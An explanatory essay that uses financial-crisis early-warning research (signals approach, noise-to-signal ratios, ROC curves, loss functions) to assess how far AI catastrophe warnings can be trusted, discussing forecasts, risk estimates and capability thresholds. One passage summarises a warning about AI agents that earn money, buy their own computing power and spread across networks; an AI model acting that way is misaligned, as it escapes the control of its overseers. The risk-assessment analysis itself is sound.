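# Judging the credibility of AI catastrophe warnings with lessons from financial crisis early-warning research

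## Warnings, false alarms and missed crises

An AI catastrophe is very large, hard-to-reverse harm caused by AI systems or by people misusing them, up to human extinction. Researchers, company executives and campaigners warn of one, and listeners have to decide how far to believe them and whether to act. No AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no past cases to check anyone's judgment against.

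Economists have worked on a similar problem for about three decades. Financial crises are also rare and costly, and there have always been plenty of people predicting them. But economists have the advantage that enough crises have happened to make a list. They could count how often a crisis followed an alarm, how often no crisis followed, and how often a crisis came without an alarm. Some of what they learned is arithmetic that applies to alarms about any rare event, and the rest depends on having a list of past crises.

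Good warners look unreliable when the events they warn about are rare. If an event happens once in a hundred years, most alarms will be false, even from a warner who does much better than chance. A false alarm is still some evidence against the warner, and we have to calculate how much.

### Currency crises, banking crises and the 1990s

Much of the early research concerned currency crises, in which a country's money quickly loses much of its value. *Systemic Banking Crises Revisited* (Laeven and Valencia, 2018) counts a currency crisis when a currency falls by at least 30 percent against the US dollar within a year, and by at least 10 percentage points more than it fell the year before. It lists 236 such crises between 1970 and 2017. A rule like this leaves out cases where a government fought off an attack on its currency by raising interest rates or selling foreign reserves. For that reason,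 the International Monetary Fund noted in 1998, most researchers preferred an index that combines falls in the exchange rate with losses of reserves.

Laeven and Valencia (2026), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, define a banking crisis as serious distress across a country's banks, such as runs and closures, together with heavy government intervention, such as nationalisations or a freeze on deposits. They drop the intervention requirement if losses are severe enough. They count 164 banking crises from 1970 to 2025, including borderline cases. That is about three a year worldwide, or a chance of somewhat under 2 percent that a given country will enter a crisis in a given year.

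Whether a forecast counts as correct depends on these definitions. In 2023 three American regional banks failed, including Silicon Valley Bank, and the Swiss bank Credit Suisse survived only through an emergency takeover. Laeven and Valencia list neither episode as a systemic crisis, because the authorities contained the trouble before it met the criteria. A forecaster who had predicted a US banking crisis for that year would be counted as having raised a false alarm.

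The search for early-warning systems took off after a series of unexpected currency crises in the 1990s. Speculative attacks broke several European exchange-rate pegs in 1992, the Mexican peso collapsed at the end of 1994, and in 1997 a crisis that began in Thailand spread through much of Asia. The G7, a group of large, rich economies, met at Halifax in June 1995 and concluded from Mexico's crisis that prevention required "an improved early warning system". Money could now leave a country so fast that governments had little time to respond, and the agencies that rate governments' debt failed to foresee the Asian crisis. *A Systematic Review of Early Warning Systems in Finance* (Namaki, Eyvazloo and Ramtinnia, 2023) collected 616 papers going back to 1976 and found that more than 90 percent appeared after 2006, and that growth in the literature tended to follow major crises.

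### The two-by-two table

In *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998) proposed a method simple enough to score. They tracked monthly indicators, such as a country's exports, and set a threshold for each. When an indicator crossed its threshold, they treated this as a signal that a currency crisis might come within the next 24 months. Each month therefore falls into one of four categories, depending on whether there was a signal and whether a crisis followed within 24 months.

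Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, filled in the boxes for a version of this model that combined the indicators into a single probability of crisis. They set the thresholds on data up to April 1995 and then tried the model on later months, which included the run-up to the Asian crisis. This is an out-of-sample test, meaning a test on events that played no part in building the model. Counting any probability above 25 percent as a signal, they got these numbers of monthly observations:

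| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 31 (correct signals) | 52 (false alarms) |
| No signal | 91 (missed crises) | 286 (correct silences) |

Four rates come out of the table. The hit rate is the share of pre-crisis months in which the model gave a signal, 31 out of 122, or 25 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of quiet months in which it gave one, 52 out of 338, or 15 percent. Precision is the share of signals that a crisis followed, 31 out of 83, or 37 percent. The base rate, which ignores the signals, is the share of all months that came before a crisis, 122 out of 460, or 27 percent. Hit rate and false-alarm rate read down the columns and precision reads across the top row, and people who argue about whether a warner is "usually wrong" often slide from one to another without noticing. (Dividing the false-alarm rate by the hit rate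 gives the noise-to-signal ratio, the economists' usual score for an indicator.)

The model was somewhat better than guessing but still not good. A crisis followed 37 percent of its signals and 24 percent of the months without a signal. It classified 69 percent of months correctly, but a model that never gave a signal would have scored 73 percent on the same months. When crises are rare, a model that never signals is nearly always correct, so the share of correct calls favours it. Precision, the share of signals that are right, is also misleading on its own. When Berg and Pattillo raised the threshold for a signal to a probability of 50 percent, the model gave only six signals and five were right, but it missed 117 of the 122 pre-crisis months.

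The counts also overstate the evidence, because the 122 pre-crisis months come from far fewer crises. With a 24-month window, many of those months precede the same crisis.

Economists use the statistical terms "type I error" and "type II error" in opposite ways when they write about crisis warnings. Berg and Pattillo call a false alarm a type I error, while Holopainen and Sarlin (2015), in *Toward robust early-warning models*, use that term for a missed crisis. Both usages are correct, because a type I error means rejecting a starting assumption that is true, and one can start by assuming either that no crisis is coming or that one is. A reader who overlooks this difference will misread which error a paper treats as worse. The plain terms "false alarm" and "missed crisis", which Holopainen and Sarlin also include in their version of the table, avoid the problem.

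### Why a good alarm is usually false

More than a quarter of the months in Berg and Pattillo's test came before a crisis, which is a very high base rate. A hypothetical example shows how a more ordinary base rate lowers precision. Suppose an excellent warner watches many countries for a total of 1,000 country-years, and a crisis strikes in 10 of them. The warner signals before 8 of the 10 crises, a hit rate of 80 percent, and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of the 990 quiet years, or 99 times. Only 8 of the 107 signals come before a crisis, so precision is about 7.5 percent and more than nine in ten alarms are false.

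In general, with hit rate $h$, false-alarm rate $f$ and base rate $b$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{h\,b}{h\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

If the base rate is 25 percent instead of 1 percent, the same warner's precision rises to about 73 percent, though the warner is no more skilful. At a base rate of 1 percent, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10 percent to about 0.8 percent for precision to reach even 50 percent.

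A signal with a precision of 7.5 percent is still useful, because it raises the chance of a crisis more than sevenfold, from 1 percent to 7.5 percent. The likelihood ratio gives the same result. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is coming than if it is not, which here is 80 percent divided by 10 percent, or 8. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 8 gives odds of 8 to 99, or about 7.5 percent. Whether that chance justifies action depends on how much harm the action would do and how much the crisis would do.

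Suppose next that this warner has given ten signals and no crisis followed any of them. If the signals are independent, the chance of such a run is about 46 percent. For a warner who gives signals at random, and whose precision is therefore the base rate of 1 percent, the chance is about 90 percent. Ten false alarms in a row are thus only about twice as likely if the warner is guessing. This weakens the complaint that people who warn about AI have cried wolf too often, but it doesn't show that they are credible, because a warner who knows nothing would have much the same record for a long time.

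### Four kinds of AI warning

The table requires a signal, an event and a period. Many AI warnings lack at least one of these, and they differ in what would show them wrong.

Some warnings are dated forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The event is defined clearly enough that we can check whether it has happened. But a median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, so an Automated Coder that arrived in 2029 would not prove his forecast wrong. A proper test would use many such forecasts and check whether about half the events happened before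 their median dates.

Forecasts can be partly checked before their final date. The same group wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, and in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) its forecasters estimated that actual progress had been roughly 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario predicted. Their dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-imposed slowdown would leave the forecasts untested. The dates are also for capabilities. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, an earlier revision put superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) at 2034 but gave no date for when AI might destroy humanity. Davila Montenegro (2026) argues in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that even if dangerous capabilities exist by 2030, separate arguments are needed to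 show that companies will deploy them, that they will defeat the safeguards and that they will then kill everyone. If the Automated Coder arrives on time, that would give much support only to the claim that dangerous capabilities will exist.

Other warnings give a probability over a set period. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems act as people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, replied to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned with a public warning. He wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade, but rated the risk from existing models as low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). Spread evenly, 10 percent over ten years is about 1 percent a year, the same as the base rate in the invented example.

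A decade without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence against an estimate of "more than 10 percent". Someone who puts the chance at 10 percent expects such a decade nine times in ten, and someone who puts it at 1 percent expects it ninety-nine times in a hundred, so it would favour the second person by a factor of only 1.1. If the catastrophe did happen, nobody would be left to assess the forecast. "More than 10 percent" is also a lower bound, so it fits a belief of 60 percent as well as one of 11 percent. Researchers can test whether people who give such numbers are well calibrated on other questions, meaning that things to which they assign 10 percent happen about one time in ten, and whether the smaller events their reasoning implies occur in the meantime.

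A conditional warning is harder to test. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a genuine loss of control over AI is "entirely possible if we do not act". If nothing goes wrong, that won't disprove the claim. Either governments and companies will have acted, so its condition was never met, or they won't have, and Ball said only that loss of control was possible. Events could count against the claim only if someone specified what acting means, named a period and attached a probability. The mechanism behind it is easier to test. Ball described AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, and researchers can check in controlled settings whether agents can do each of these things.

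The AI warning most similar to the economists' signal is a measured indicator that crosses a threshold. In December 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which sets levels of dangerous capability and the company's response to them. OpenAI rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, "High" for cyber capabilities, and later announced after new tests that it "cannot rule out" the next level, "Critical". It set the levels before taking the measurements, as Kaminsky and colleagues did with their thresholds.

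Such a signal could be wrong in two ways. The model might lack the capability, which outside testers can check fairly soon. Or the model might have the capability but cause no great harm. Checking that requires a defined harm, a set period and many threshold crossings, most of which have yet to occur. A rule that raises the alarm whenever a company cannot show that a model lacks a capability will also produce false alarms by design, because doubt alone triggers it.

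A call for precaution differs from all of these because it makes no prediction. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the tools are for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. If ten calm years go by, the signatories will not have raised a false alarm. A critic has to argue instead that the tools cost too much, or that the chance of needing them is too small to justify the expense. Davila Montenegro holds that a credible mechanism of severe harm can justify precaution before anyone has a precise probability. That seems right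 for cheap measures such as independent testing. The argument gets weaker as the measures get more expensive, and a long halt to AI development would need at least a rough probability to justify it.

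## Scoring an indicator by its noise-to-signal ratio

An indicator that crosses its threshold often will catch more crises but also give more false alarms, so neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate works as a score by itself. Kaminsky and colleagues divided the false-alarm rate by the hit rate, which let them rank export growth against share prices or any other monthly series. Economists call their method the signals approach. Applying it requires a choice at nearly every step, and some of those choices largely decide the result.

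### From monthly data to a score

The first step is to define a crisis. Kaminsky and colleagues built an index for each country from the monthly fall in its exchange rate and the monthly fall in its foreign reserves, weighted so that the two parts vary equally. They counted a currency crisis when the index was more than three standard deviations above its average. Edison rebuilt the method at the US Federal Reserve in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (2000) and found that a cutoff of 2.5 standard deviations better matched Kaminsky and colleagues' list of crises.

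The 24 months before each crisis then count as pre-crisis months, and all other months count as quiet. Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000) point out in *Some Policy Issues Regarding an Early Warning System* that the score gives every signal in that window the same credit, whether it comes a year or a month before the crisis, although a government can do far more with a year's warning.

The researcher next sets a threshold for each indicator as a percentile, such as the most extreme 10 percent of months, and applies the same percentile to every country. The value at that percentile differs from country to country. Edison's 10 percent threshold for losses of foreign reserves was a fall of about 9 percent over a year in Thailand, 22 percent in Korea and 50 percent in Mexico. A loss of 25 percent would therefore be a signal in Thailand and Korea but not in Mexico.

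Each month then goes into one of the four boxes of the two-by-two table. With A for correct signals, B for false alarms, C for missed crises and D for correct silences, the score is

$$\text{noise-to-signal ratio} = \frac{B/(B+D)}{A/(A+C)}$$

An indicator that signals at random scores about 1, because it signals in about the same share of quiet months as pre-crisis months. Dividing B by A instead would make every indicator look bad, since quiet months far outnumber pre-crisis months. A note in Berg and Pattillo's paper misprints the formula for precision, A/(A+B), as A/(A+C), which is the hit rate.

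The researcher computes each indicator's ratio at a range of thresholds, keeps the threshold that gives the lowest ratio, and then combines the indicators. Kaminsky (2000), in *Currency and Banking Crises*, tried four ways to combine them, including a plain count of how many were signalling. The best forecasts came from weighting each signal by the inverse of its indicator's ratio, so that an indicator with a ratio of 0.2 counts for 5 and one with a ratio of 0.4 counts for 2.5. Kaminsky turned the weighted total into a probability by looking up how often a crisis had followed within 24 months when the total had been at a similar level.

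### Which indicators scored well

In *Early Warning System* (2000), Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky applied the method to 25 countries, with 29 banking crises and 87 currency crises. Some of their results for the monthly indicators are below. The "gain" is the chance of a crisis after a signal minus the base rate, in percentage points.

| Indicator | Banking crises: ratio | Chance after a signal | Gain | Currency crises: ratio | Chance after a signal | Gain |
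|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate | 0.35 | 24.0% | +14.1 | 0.22 | 62.1% | +35.2 |
| Share prices | 0.46 | 23.4% | +11.2 | 0.46 | 47.6% | +18.3 |
| Output | 0.54 | 17.3% | +7.2 | 0.57 | 43.0% | +12.5 |
| Exports | 0.68 | 14.3% | +4.2 | 0.51 | 42.4% | +15.0 |
| Bank deposits | 0.73 | 12.9% | +3.1 | 1.32 | 22.3% | −5.2 |
| Imports | 1.75 | 6.0% | −4.1 | 0.87 | 30.1% | +2.9 |

The real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for price differences between countries) has the lowest noise-to-signal ratio for both currency and banking crises. It gives a signal when the currency becomes unusually expensive compared with its trend. Imports are useless as a warning of banking crises because a banking crisis was less likely after an import signal than in an average month.

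Banking crises were harder to predict. For 11 of the 15 monthly indicators, a signal raised the chance of a banking crisis by less than five percentage points. Reinhart and colleagues suggest this is because there were fewer banking crises to learn from and because it takes judgment to say when trouble at banks has become a crisis.

The ranking barely changed when Reinhart and colleagues added five countries to an earlier sample of 20, and they took this as a sign that it would hold elsewhere. This is only a mild test, because 20 of the 25 countries were the same. Individual scores were less stable. Bank deposits score 0.73 for banking crises in the table, but they scored above 1 in Kaminsky's 20-country sample. Edison, using the same 20 countries and the same published data source, found the same top three indicators for currency crises but could not closely reproduce the other results.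 In the original study, 13 of 14 indicators signalled at least once before at least half of the crises, compared with only 7 in Edison's version. Edison attributes the differences to data revisions and uncertainty about how the original study handled missing months.

The evidence for the real exchange rate as an indicator has held up better than the method's finer details. Frankel and Saravelos (2010) reviewed more than eighty earlier papers and found that the two most useful indicators were central bank reserves and past movements in the real exchange rate.

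### The ratio is a likelihood ratio upside down

A signal's likelihood ratio, the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, is the inverse of its noise-to-signal ratio. A ratio of 0.35 means that signals are about 2.9 times as common in pre-crisis months as in quiet ones. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio, a step known as Bayes' rule, is therefore the same as dividing them by the noise-to-signal ratio:

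$$\text{odds of a crisis after a signal} = \frac{\text{odds of a crisis before the signal}}{\text{noise-to-signal ratio}}$$

The table's figures follow this rule. For banking crises and the real exchange rate, the base rate is 24.0 minus 14.1, or 9.9 percent, which gives odds of 0.099 to 0.901, or 0.110. Dividing by the noise-to-signal ratio of 0.35 gives odds of 0.314, or a probability of about 24 percent, as in the table. For imports, the base rate is 10.1 percent, and dividing its odds by 1.75 gives a probability of 6.0 percent.

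The real exchange rate reached 62 percent precision for currency crises but only 24 percent for banking crises, mostly because currency crises had a higher base rate, about 27 percent. At that base rate, an indicator with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.35 would have reached a precision of about 51 percent.

A warner's false-alarm rate limits how much a warning can raise the listener's odds of a catastrophe, even one that has never happened, such as an AI catastrophe. A hit rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so the likelihood ratio of a signal cannot exceed one divided by the false-alarm rate. Someone who has raised the alarm in one quiet year out of five can have a likelihood ratio of at most 5. Someone who raises it every year has a false-alarm rate of 100 percent, so another repetition should not change the listener's odds. This calculation assumes that the recent years really were quiet, which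 is not yet settled for warnings about the next decade. The limit applies only to the fact that this person is warning again, and the listener can weigh any new evidence separately.

Combining signals is harder. If two indicators were independent, we could use Bayes' rule and multiply their likelihood ratios. Kaminsky's index instead adds the ratios and uses the historical record to turn the sum into a probability. Economic indicators usually aren't independent, because an overvalued currency hurts exports and falling exports hurt output, so multiplying would count much of the evidence twice. Similarly, ten researchers who warn of an AI catastrophe because they have read the same three papers provide much less evidence than ten who reached the conclusion separately, and anyone who multiplies the first group's likelihood ratios will be far too confident.

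### Why the lowest ratio picks thresholds that miss most crises

The noise-to-signal ratio measures how much more often crises follow an indicator's signals than they would follow random ones, and gives little weight to how many crises occur without a signal. Minimising it therefore does not balance the risk of many false signals against the risk of missing many crises, although Kaminsky and colleagues say their thresholds do so.

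We can illustrate the problem with a hypothetical indicator. Its values follow a bell curve in quiet months and the same curve, shifted up by one standard deviation, in pre-crisis months. This lets us calculate the rates at three thresholds, measured in standard deviations above the quiet-month average.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 50.0% | 0.32 |
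| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 0.06 |

The strictest threshold has by far the best noise-to-signal ratio, even though it misses almost 98 percent of pre-crisis months. The ratio has no minimum because it keeps falling as the threshold rises. In real data, a threshold crossed in only one pre-crisis month and no quiet months would score zero, the best possible ratio.

The search therefore needs a limit, and that limit often determines which threshold is chosen. Edison searched between the most extreme 10 percent of months and the most extreme 20 percent. For a large majority of the indicators, the lowest ratio was at 10 percent, the strictest threshold allowed. A 10 percent threshold also limits the hit rate, because an indicator can signal in only 30 of the roughly 300 months in 25 years of data. A country with four crises has 96 pre-crisis months, so even an indicator that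 never gave a false alarm would miss at least 66 of them.

Berg and Pattillo's 1997 data show the same thing in a working model. When the model signaled at any probability above 25 percent, its noise-to-signal ratio was 0.61. Raising the cutoff to 50 percent left only six signals and lowered the ratio to 0.07. By the ratio alone, the version that rarely signals is more than eight times better.

Edison also ranked indicators by the share of crises that at least one signal preceded. On that measure, in a larger sample of 28 countries, the real exchange rate fell from first place to fifteenth. It had signalled month after month before some crises but not at all before many others. This measure has the opposite fault, however, because it strongly favours indicators that signal often. An indicator that signalled at random in 10 percent of months, independently each month, would give at least one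 signal in 92 percent of 24-month windows. Real indicators signal in clusters, which lowers the figure. A claim that somebody "predicted" most past crises means little until we know how often they also predicted one in quiet times.

Choosing a threshold that balances the two errors requires judging how bad each one is. Later researchers expressed that judgment by giving each error a weight.

### The Asian crises as a test

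Berg and Pattillo asked what a forecaster using these models in late 1996 would have known about the crises of 1997. They set thresholds using data only through April 1995, because a forecaster in April 1997, just before the Thai crisis, could not yet know whether a crisis would follow within 24 months of any later date.

With the cutoff at 25 percent, they found that under the signals approach "most crises are missed and most alarms are false", but that the model still beat guessing. Their statistical test put the probability of uninformative signals doing this well at about 1.4 percent. That figure is too low because the test treats overlapping months as independent.

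Precision hides how much worse the model performed on new data. *Safety from Currency Crashes* (Osband and Van Rijckeghem, 2000) reports the model's results on the older data used to build it, where it signalled in 41 percent of pre-crisis months and 15 percent of quiet ones, a noise-to-signal ratio of about 0.37. On the new data the hit rate fell to 25 percent while the false-alarm rate stayed at 15 percent, so the ratio rose to 0.61. Yet 63 percent of signals were false alarms in both datasets, because crises had become more common and this offset the weaker signal. By my calculation from these figures, the base rate rose from about 18 percent to 27 percent.

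The model was also weak on the countries that mattered most. Throughout 1996 it put the risk below 17 percent for Thailand and Indonesia and above 30 percent for Brazil and the Philippines, neither of which had a crisis in 1997 by the study's definition. Brazil's currency crashed in January 1999, a few weeks too late for even the last 1996 signal to count.

The two rival models did worse. One had explained 69 percent of the variation in how hard the Mexican crisis of 1994–95 hit 20 other countries. When Berg and Pattillo updated the data and added three countries, the figure fell to 44 percent, and even the best version explained only 5 percent of the variation in how countries ranked in 1997. The other model explained 11 percent, and the signals approach 28 percent. A later paper slightly changed the first model and got good "forecasts" of 1997, but its author already knew what had happened.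 Berg and Pattillo think only crises that come after a model's design are a tough enough test.

Kaminsky reported better results for the same crises. In her calculations, the probability of a currency crisis in Thailand rose from 20 percent in 1995 to about 100 percent in 1997. It reached about 80 percent in the Philippines and 70 percent in Malaysia, but hardly changed in Indonesia. The results differ partly because Berg and Pattillo ranked countries by their 1996 probabilities, while Kaminsky's probabilities peaked in 1997, the year of the crisis. She also concentrated on four countries that had crises, whereas Berg and Pattillo counted every month in 23 countries, including the false alarms. Their count is more useful for judging how far to trust the next signal.

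### Forecasts made before the event

The best evidence comes from forecasts recorded before the outcome was known. IMF staff have tracked several models of currency crises in this way since 1999. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) describes the results as mixed. Of two long-horizon models, one did well compared with guesswork, sovereign credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores, while the evidence on the other was unclear. Two short-horizon models from the private sector generally did poorly.

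One clear success among four models could be partly luck. The comparison with ratings and analysts matters more, because the usual alternative to a noisy model is a person's judgment, which can also be wrong. Edison reached a similar view in 2000 and recommended the models as a diagnostic tool alongside ordinary monitoring of each country. Berg and Pattillo note that a successful model may stop working once published, because governments and lenders react to its signals, and no test on past data can remove this problem.

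### Looking for safety instead of danger

Osband and Van Rijckeghem instead looked for conditions that had never been followed by a currency crash within 12 months. For each indicator, they found the healthiest value recorded in any pre-crisis month and called everything healthier "safe or near-safe". No emerging market in their data, for example, had suffered a crash within a year of holding reserves worth more than 343 percent of its short-term foreign debt. They combined nine rules of this kind, and a country that met any one of them counted as safe.

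The data covered 31 emerging markets from 1985 to 1998. The rules classed 1,502 of the 3,178 quiet months, or 47 percent, as safe. All 523 pre-crisis months fell outside the safe zone because the authors had drawn the boundary to exclude them. If we count every month outside the zone as an alarm, 76 percent of the alarms were false and the noise-to-signal ratio was 0.53, worse than that of the real exchange rate.

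The noise-to-signal ratio understates the method's value because it doesn't measure how much the absence of a signal lowers the odds of a crisis. A separate likelihood ratio measures this, the share of pre-crisis months without a signal divided by the share of quiet months without one. In the 1997 test of the signals approach it was 0.88, so a month without a signal cut the odds of a crisis by only 12 percent. By contrast, Osband and Van Rijckeghem estimated the remaining risk for a month inside the safe zone at less than 1 percent.

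Their estimate starts from $C$ pre-crisis months that all fell short of a boundary. The chance that the next one will exceed them all is 1 in $C+1$. By Bayes' rule, a month inside the zone then has a risk of roughly 1 in $S$, where $S$ is the number of quiet months already in the zone. A rule therefore needs about 99 such months to support a risk estimate of 1 percent. The argument assumes that months are independent, but consecutive months in one country are very similar, which is why their preferred rules had several hundred quiet months.

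The rules passed two checks on other data. None would have classified Brazil as safe before its crash of January 1999. Missing data on foreign debt meant that only some of the rules could be tested on 22 industrial countries, but none of those would have classified a pre-crisis month there as safe. However, a single crisis in a healthy-looking country can ruin an indicator. Nigeria's currency crashed in 1992 although its real exchange rate had fallen by 75 percent over the previous four years, and that one case made the real exchange rate, the best indicator by the noise-to-signal ratio, nearly useless for identifying safe periods.

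Finding the limit of a safe zone also requires data on past crises. AI systems have not yet caused a catastrophe, so this method would class all of them as safe and could not show where safety ends. A claim that a particular model is too weak to cause a catastrophe has to rest on tests of what the model can do.

### More flexible models

The signals approach treats each indicator separately and reduces it to a yes or no. Machine-learning methods can use the full values and find combinations, such as fast credit growth that is dangerous only when share prices are also high, but they can also find combinations that fit past crises by chance.

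*Does machine learning help us predict banking crises?* (Beutel, List and von Schweinitz, 2019) compares several machine-learning methods with a logit model, which turns a weighted sum of indicators into a probability, using about 45 years of data from advanced economies. The machine-learning methods often fitted the past extremely well, but the logit model did better when each method had to forecast later crises from earlier data alone. By contrast, in *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction* (Bluwstein and colleagues, 2023), which uses data on 17 countries from 1870 to 2016, most of the machine-learning models beat the logit model out of sample.

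The longer history may explain part of the difference, because a flexible model needs many examples to distinguish patterns from coincidences. Faster computers don't provide those examples, and only about three banking crises occur worldwide each year.

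## Choosing the threshold by weighing the two errors

Two finance ministries can use the same crisis model and rightly choose different thresholds. A ministry that stands to lose more from a missed crisis, or less from a false alarm, should set a lower threshold.

Economists write such preferences into a loss function, a formula that adds up the harm from both errors. The usual version gives a missed crisis a weight of μ, a number between 0 and 1, and a false alarm a weight of 1 − μ. Over N periods,

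$$L(\mu)=\mu\,\frac{\text{missed crises}}{N}+(1-\mu)\,\frac{\text{false alarms}}{N}$$

At μ = 0.5 the two errors are equally bad. At μ = 0.8 a missed crisis is four times as bad as a false alarm.

The 460 months in Berg and Pattillo's 1997 test show how much the choice of threshold depends on μ. The table below gives the weighted sum of errors (not divided by 460) for the model's two cutoffs and for two rules that need no model.

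| Rule | Missed crises | False alarms | Loss at μ = 0.5 | Loss at μ = 0.7 | Loss at μ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never signal | 122 | 0 | 61.0 | 85.4 | 97.6 |
| Signal above 50% | 117 | 1 | **59.0** | 82.2 | 93.8 |
| Signal above 25% | 91 | 52 | 71.5 | **79.3** | 83.2 |
| Always signal | 0 | 338 | 169.0 | 101.4 | **67.6** |

The best rule, in bold, differs in each column. For someone who thinks a missed crisis is four times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule is to ignore this model and signal every month.

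Sarlin (2013), in *On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems*, turned this comparison into a score called usefulness. It is the loss from the better of the two no-model rules minus the loss from the model. With base rate $b$,

$$U(\mu)=\min\{\mu b,\ (1-\mu)(1-b)\}-L(\mu)$$

Dividing by the first term gives relative usefulness, the share of the possible gain that the model achieves. At μ = 0.7, the 25 percent cutoff gains 6.1 of a possible 85.4, or about 7 percent. At μ = 0.8, its usefulness is negative.

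Drehmann and Juselius (2012), in *Improving EWIs for banking crises* (EWIs are early-warning indicators), equate signalling all the time with permanent minimum standards, such as a fixed amount of capital that every bank must hold. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe far more than a false alarm may likewise prefer permanent safety rules, in which case no single warning, good or bad, changes much.

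### The ROC curve

A researcher who doesn't know the user's μ can instead show all of an indicator's trade-offs by plotting its hit rate against its false-alarm rate while lowering the threshold. The result is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which comes from the analysis of radar signals in the Second World War. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes its use in finance. An indicator no better than chance gives a diagonal line, because lowering the threshold raises both rates equally. A perfect indicator's curve goes straight up to a hit rate of 100 percent before it moves to the right. Real indicators' curves lie in between and flatten as the threshold drops, so each extra hit brings more false alarms than the last.

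A user should stop where the curve's slope equals

$$\frac{1-\mu}{\mu}\times\frac{1-b}{b}$$

A person who cares more about missed crises has a higher μ and therefore stops further along, on a flatter part of the curve.

The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises the whole curve in one number. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect indicator, and it equals the chance that the indicator is higher in a randomly chosen pre-crisis month than in a randomly chosen quiet one. Raising the threshold could make the noise-to-signal ratio of the previous section's bell-curve indicator arbitrarily low, but the indicator's AUC is 0.76 whatever the threshold.

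Drehmann and Juselius chose the AUC because policymakers seldom know the costs and benefits of acting. In an earlier simulation, Drehmann had found that plausible costs and benefits implied almost the whole range of preferences between the two errors, including caring about only one of them. BIS's *Evaluating EWIs with the AUC* (2014) explains that the AUC measures the average gain over guessing across all preferences. That is a weakness for anyone who knows their preference, because they will use only one part of the ROC curve, where two indicators with the same AUC can differ a lot.

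### Whether the base rate belongs in the formula

Sarlin's loss function puts a weight on each individual error. An older one, which Lucia Alessi and Carsten Detken used in 2011, puts weights on the error rates. With a weight θ between 0 and 1, it is

$$\theta\times(\text{share of pre-crisis periods missed})+(1-\theta)\times(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The difference matters when crises are rare. Suppose 40 of 1,000 country-years come before a crisis. Missing one of them raises the missed-crisis rate by 1/40, while a false alarm raises the false-alarm rate by 1/960. Setting θ at 0.5 therefore makes one missed pre-crisis year count as much as 24 false alarms, though a policymaker may think it treats the two errors equally. Researchers have most often used values of θ near 0.5.

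In *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, Alessi and Detken (2014) replied that including the base rate in the formula makes the result too sensitive to small changes in the preference parameter and hard to use for policy. They recommended keeping the simpler version.

A worked example supports their point about sensitivity. Suppose a model has the 1997 test's hit rate of 25 percent and false-alarm rate of 15 percent. At that test's base rate of 27 percent, the model does better than either never signaling or always signaling when μ is between 0.63 and 0.76. At a base rate of 4 percent, it does so only when μ is between 0.94 and 0.96. A policymaker with a μ of 0.93 should then never signal, while one with a μ of 0.97 should always signal, and hardly anyone can state a preference that exactly.

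Much of this trouble comes from the scale, though. The range from 0.94 to 0.96 means that a missed crisis is between about 15 and 27 times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio that policymakers can think about. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2021) also show in *Optimizing Policymakers' Loss Functions in Crisis Prediction* that the two functions give identical thresholds if the user converts θ into μ correctly. The conversion depends on the base rate, so a user of the older formula has to change θ whenever crises become more or less common. For rare events Sarlin's version seems better, because the harm from one missed crisis doesn't depend on how often crises happen.

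### Fixing the threshold in advance

Both versions leave the researcher to search past data for the threshold with the lowest loss. Sarlin and von Schweinitz recommend skipping the search. Suppose a model puts the probability of a crisis at p. Staying silent has an expected loss of μp, and signalling has an expected loss of (1 − μ)(1 − p). These are equal when

$$p=1-\mu$$

so a policymaker with μ = 0.8 should signal whenever the probability is above 20 percent. (One sentence in the paper attaches μ to false alarms, but its formulas and its table of costs attach it to missed crises.)

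Sarlin and von Schweinitz's 2017 working paper of the same title tests this on an existing model of financial crises in 28 countries. They re-estimated the model each quarter from 2005 to 2009 and found the best threshold each time, with μ fixed at 0.8. The best threshold varied between about 13 and 28 percent. A country with a steady 20 percent risk would have had its alarm switch on and off, and its government would have had good reason to ignore the next signal.

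Searching for the best threshold can also make a model look skilled when it isn't. Sarlin and von Schweinitz simulated events that had no connection with the indicators, and the fitted model still had positive usefulness. The spurious gain was 0.03 with 100 observations and 0.0018 with 10,000. Crisis researchers work with samples much closer to 100.

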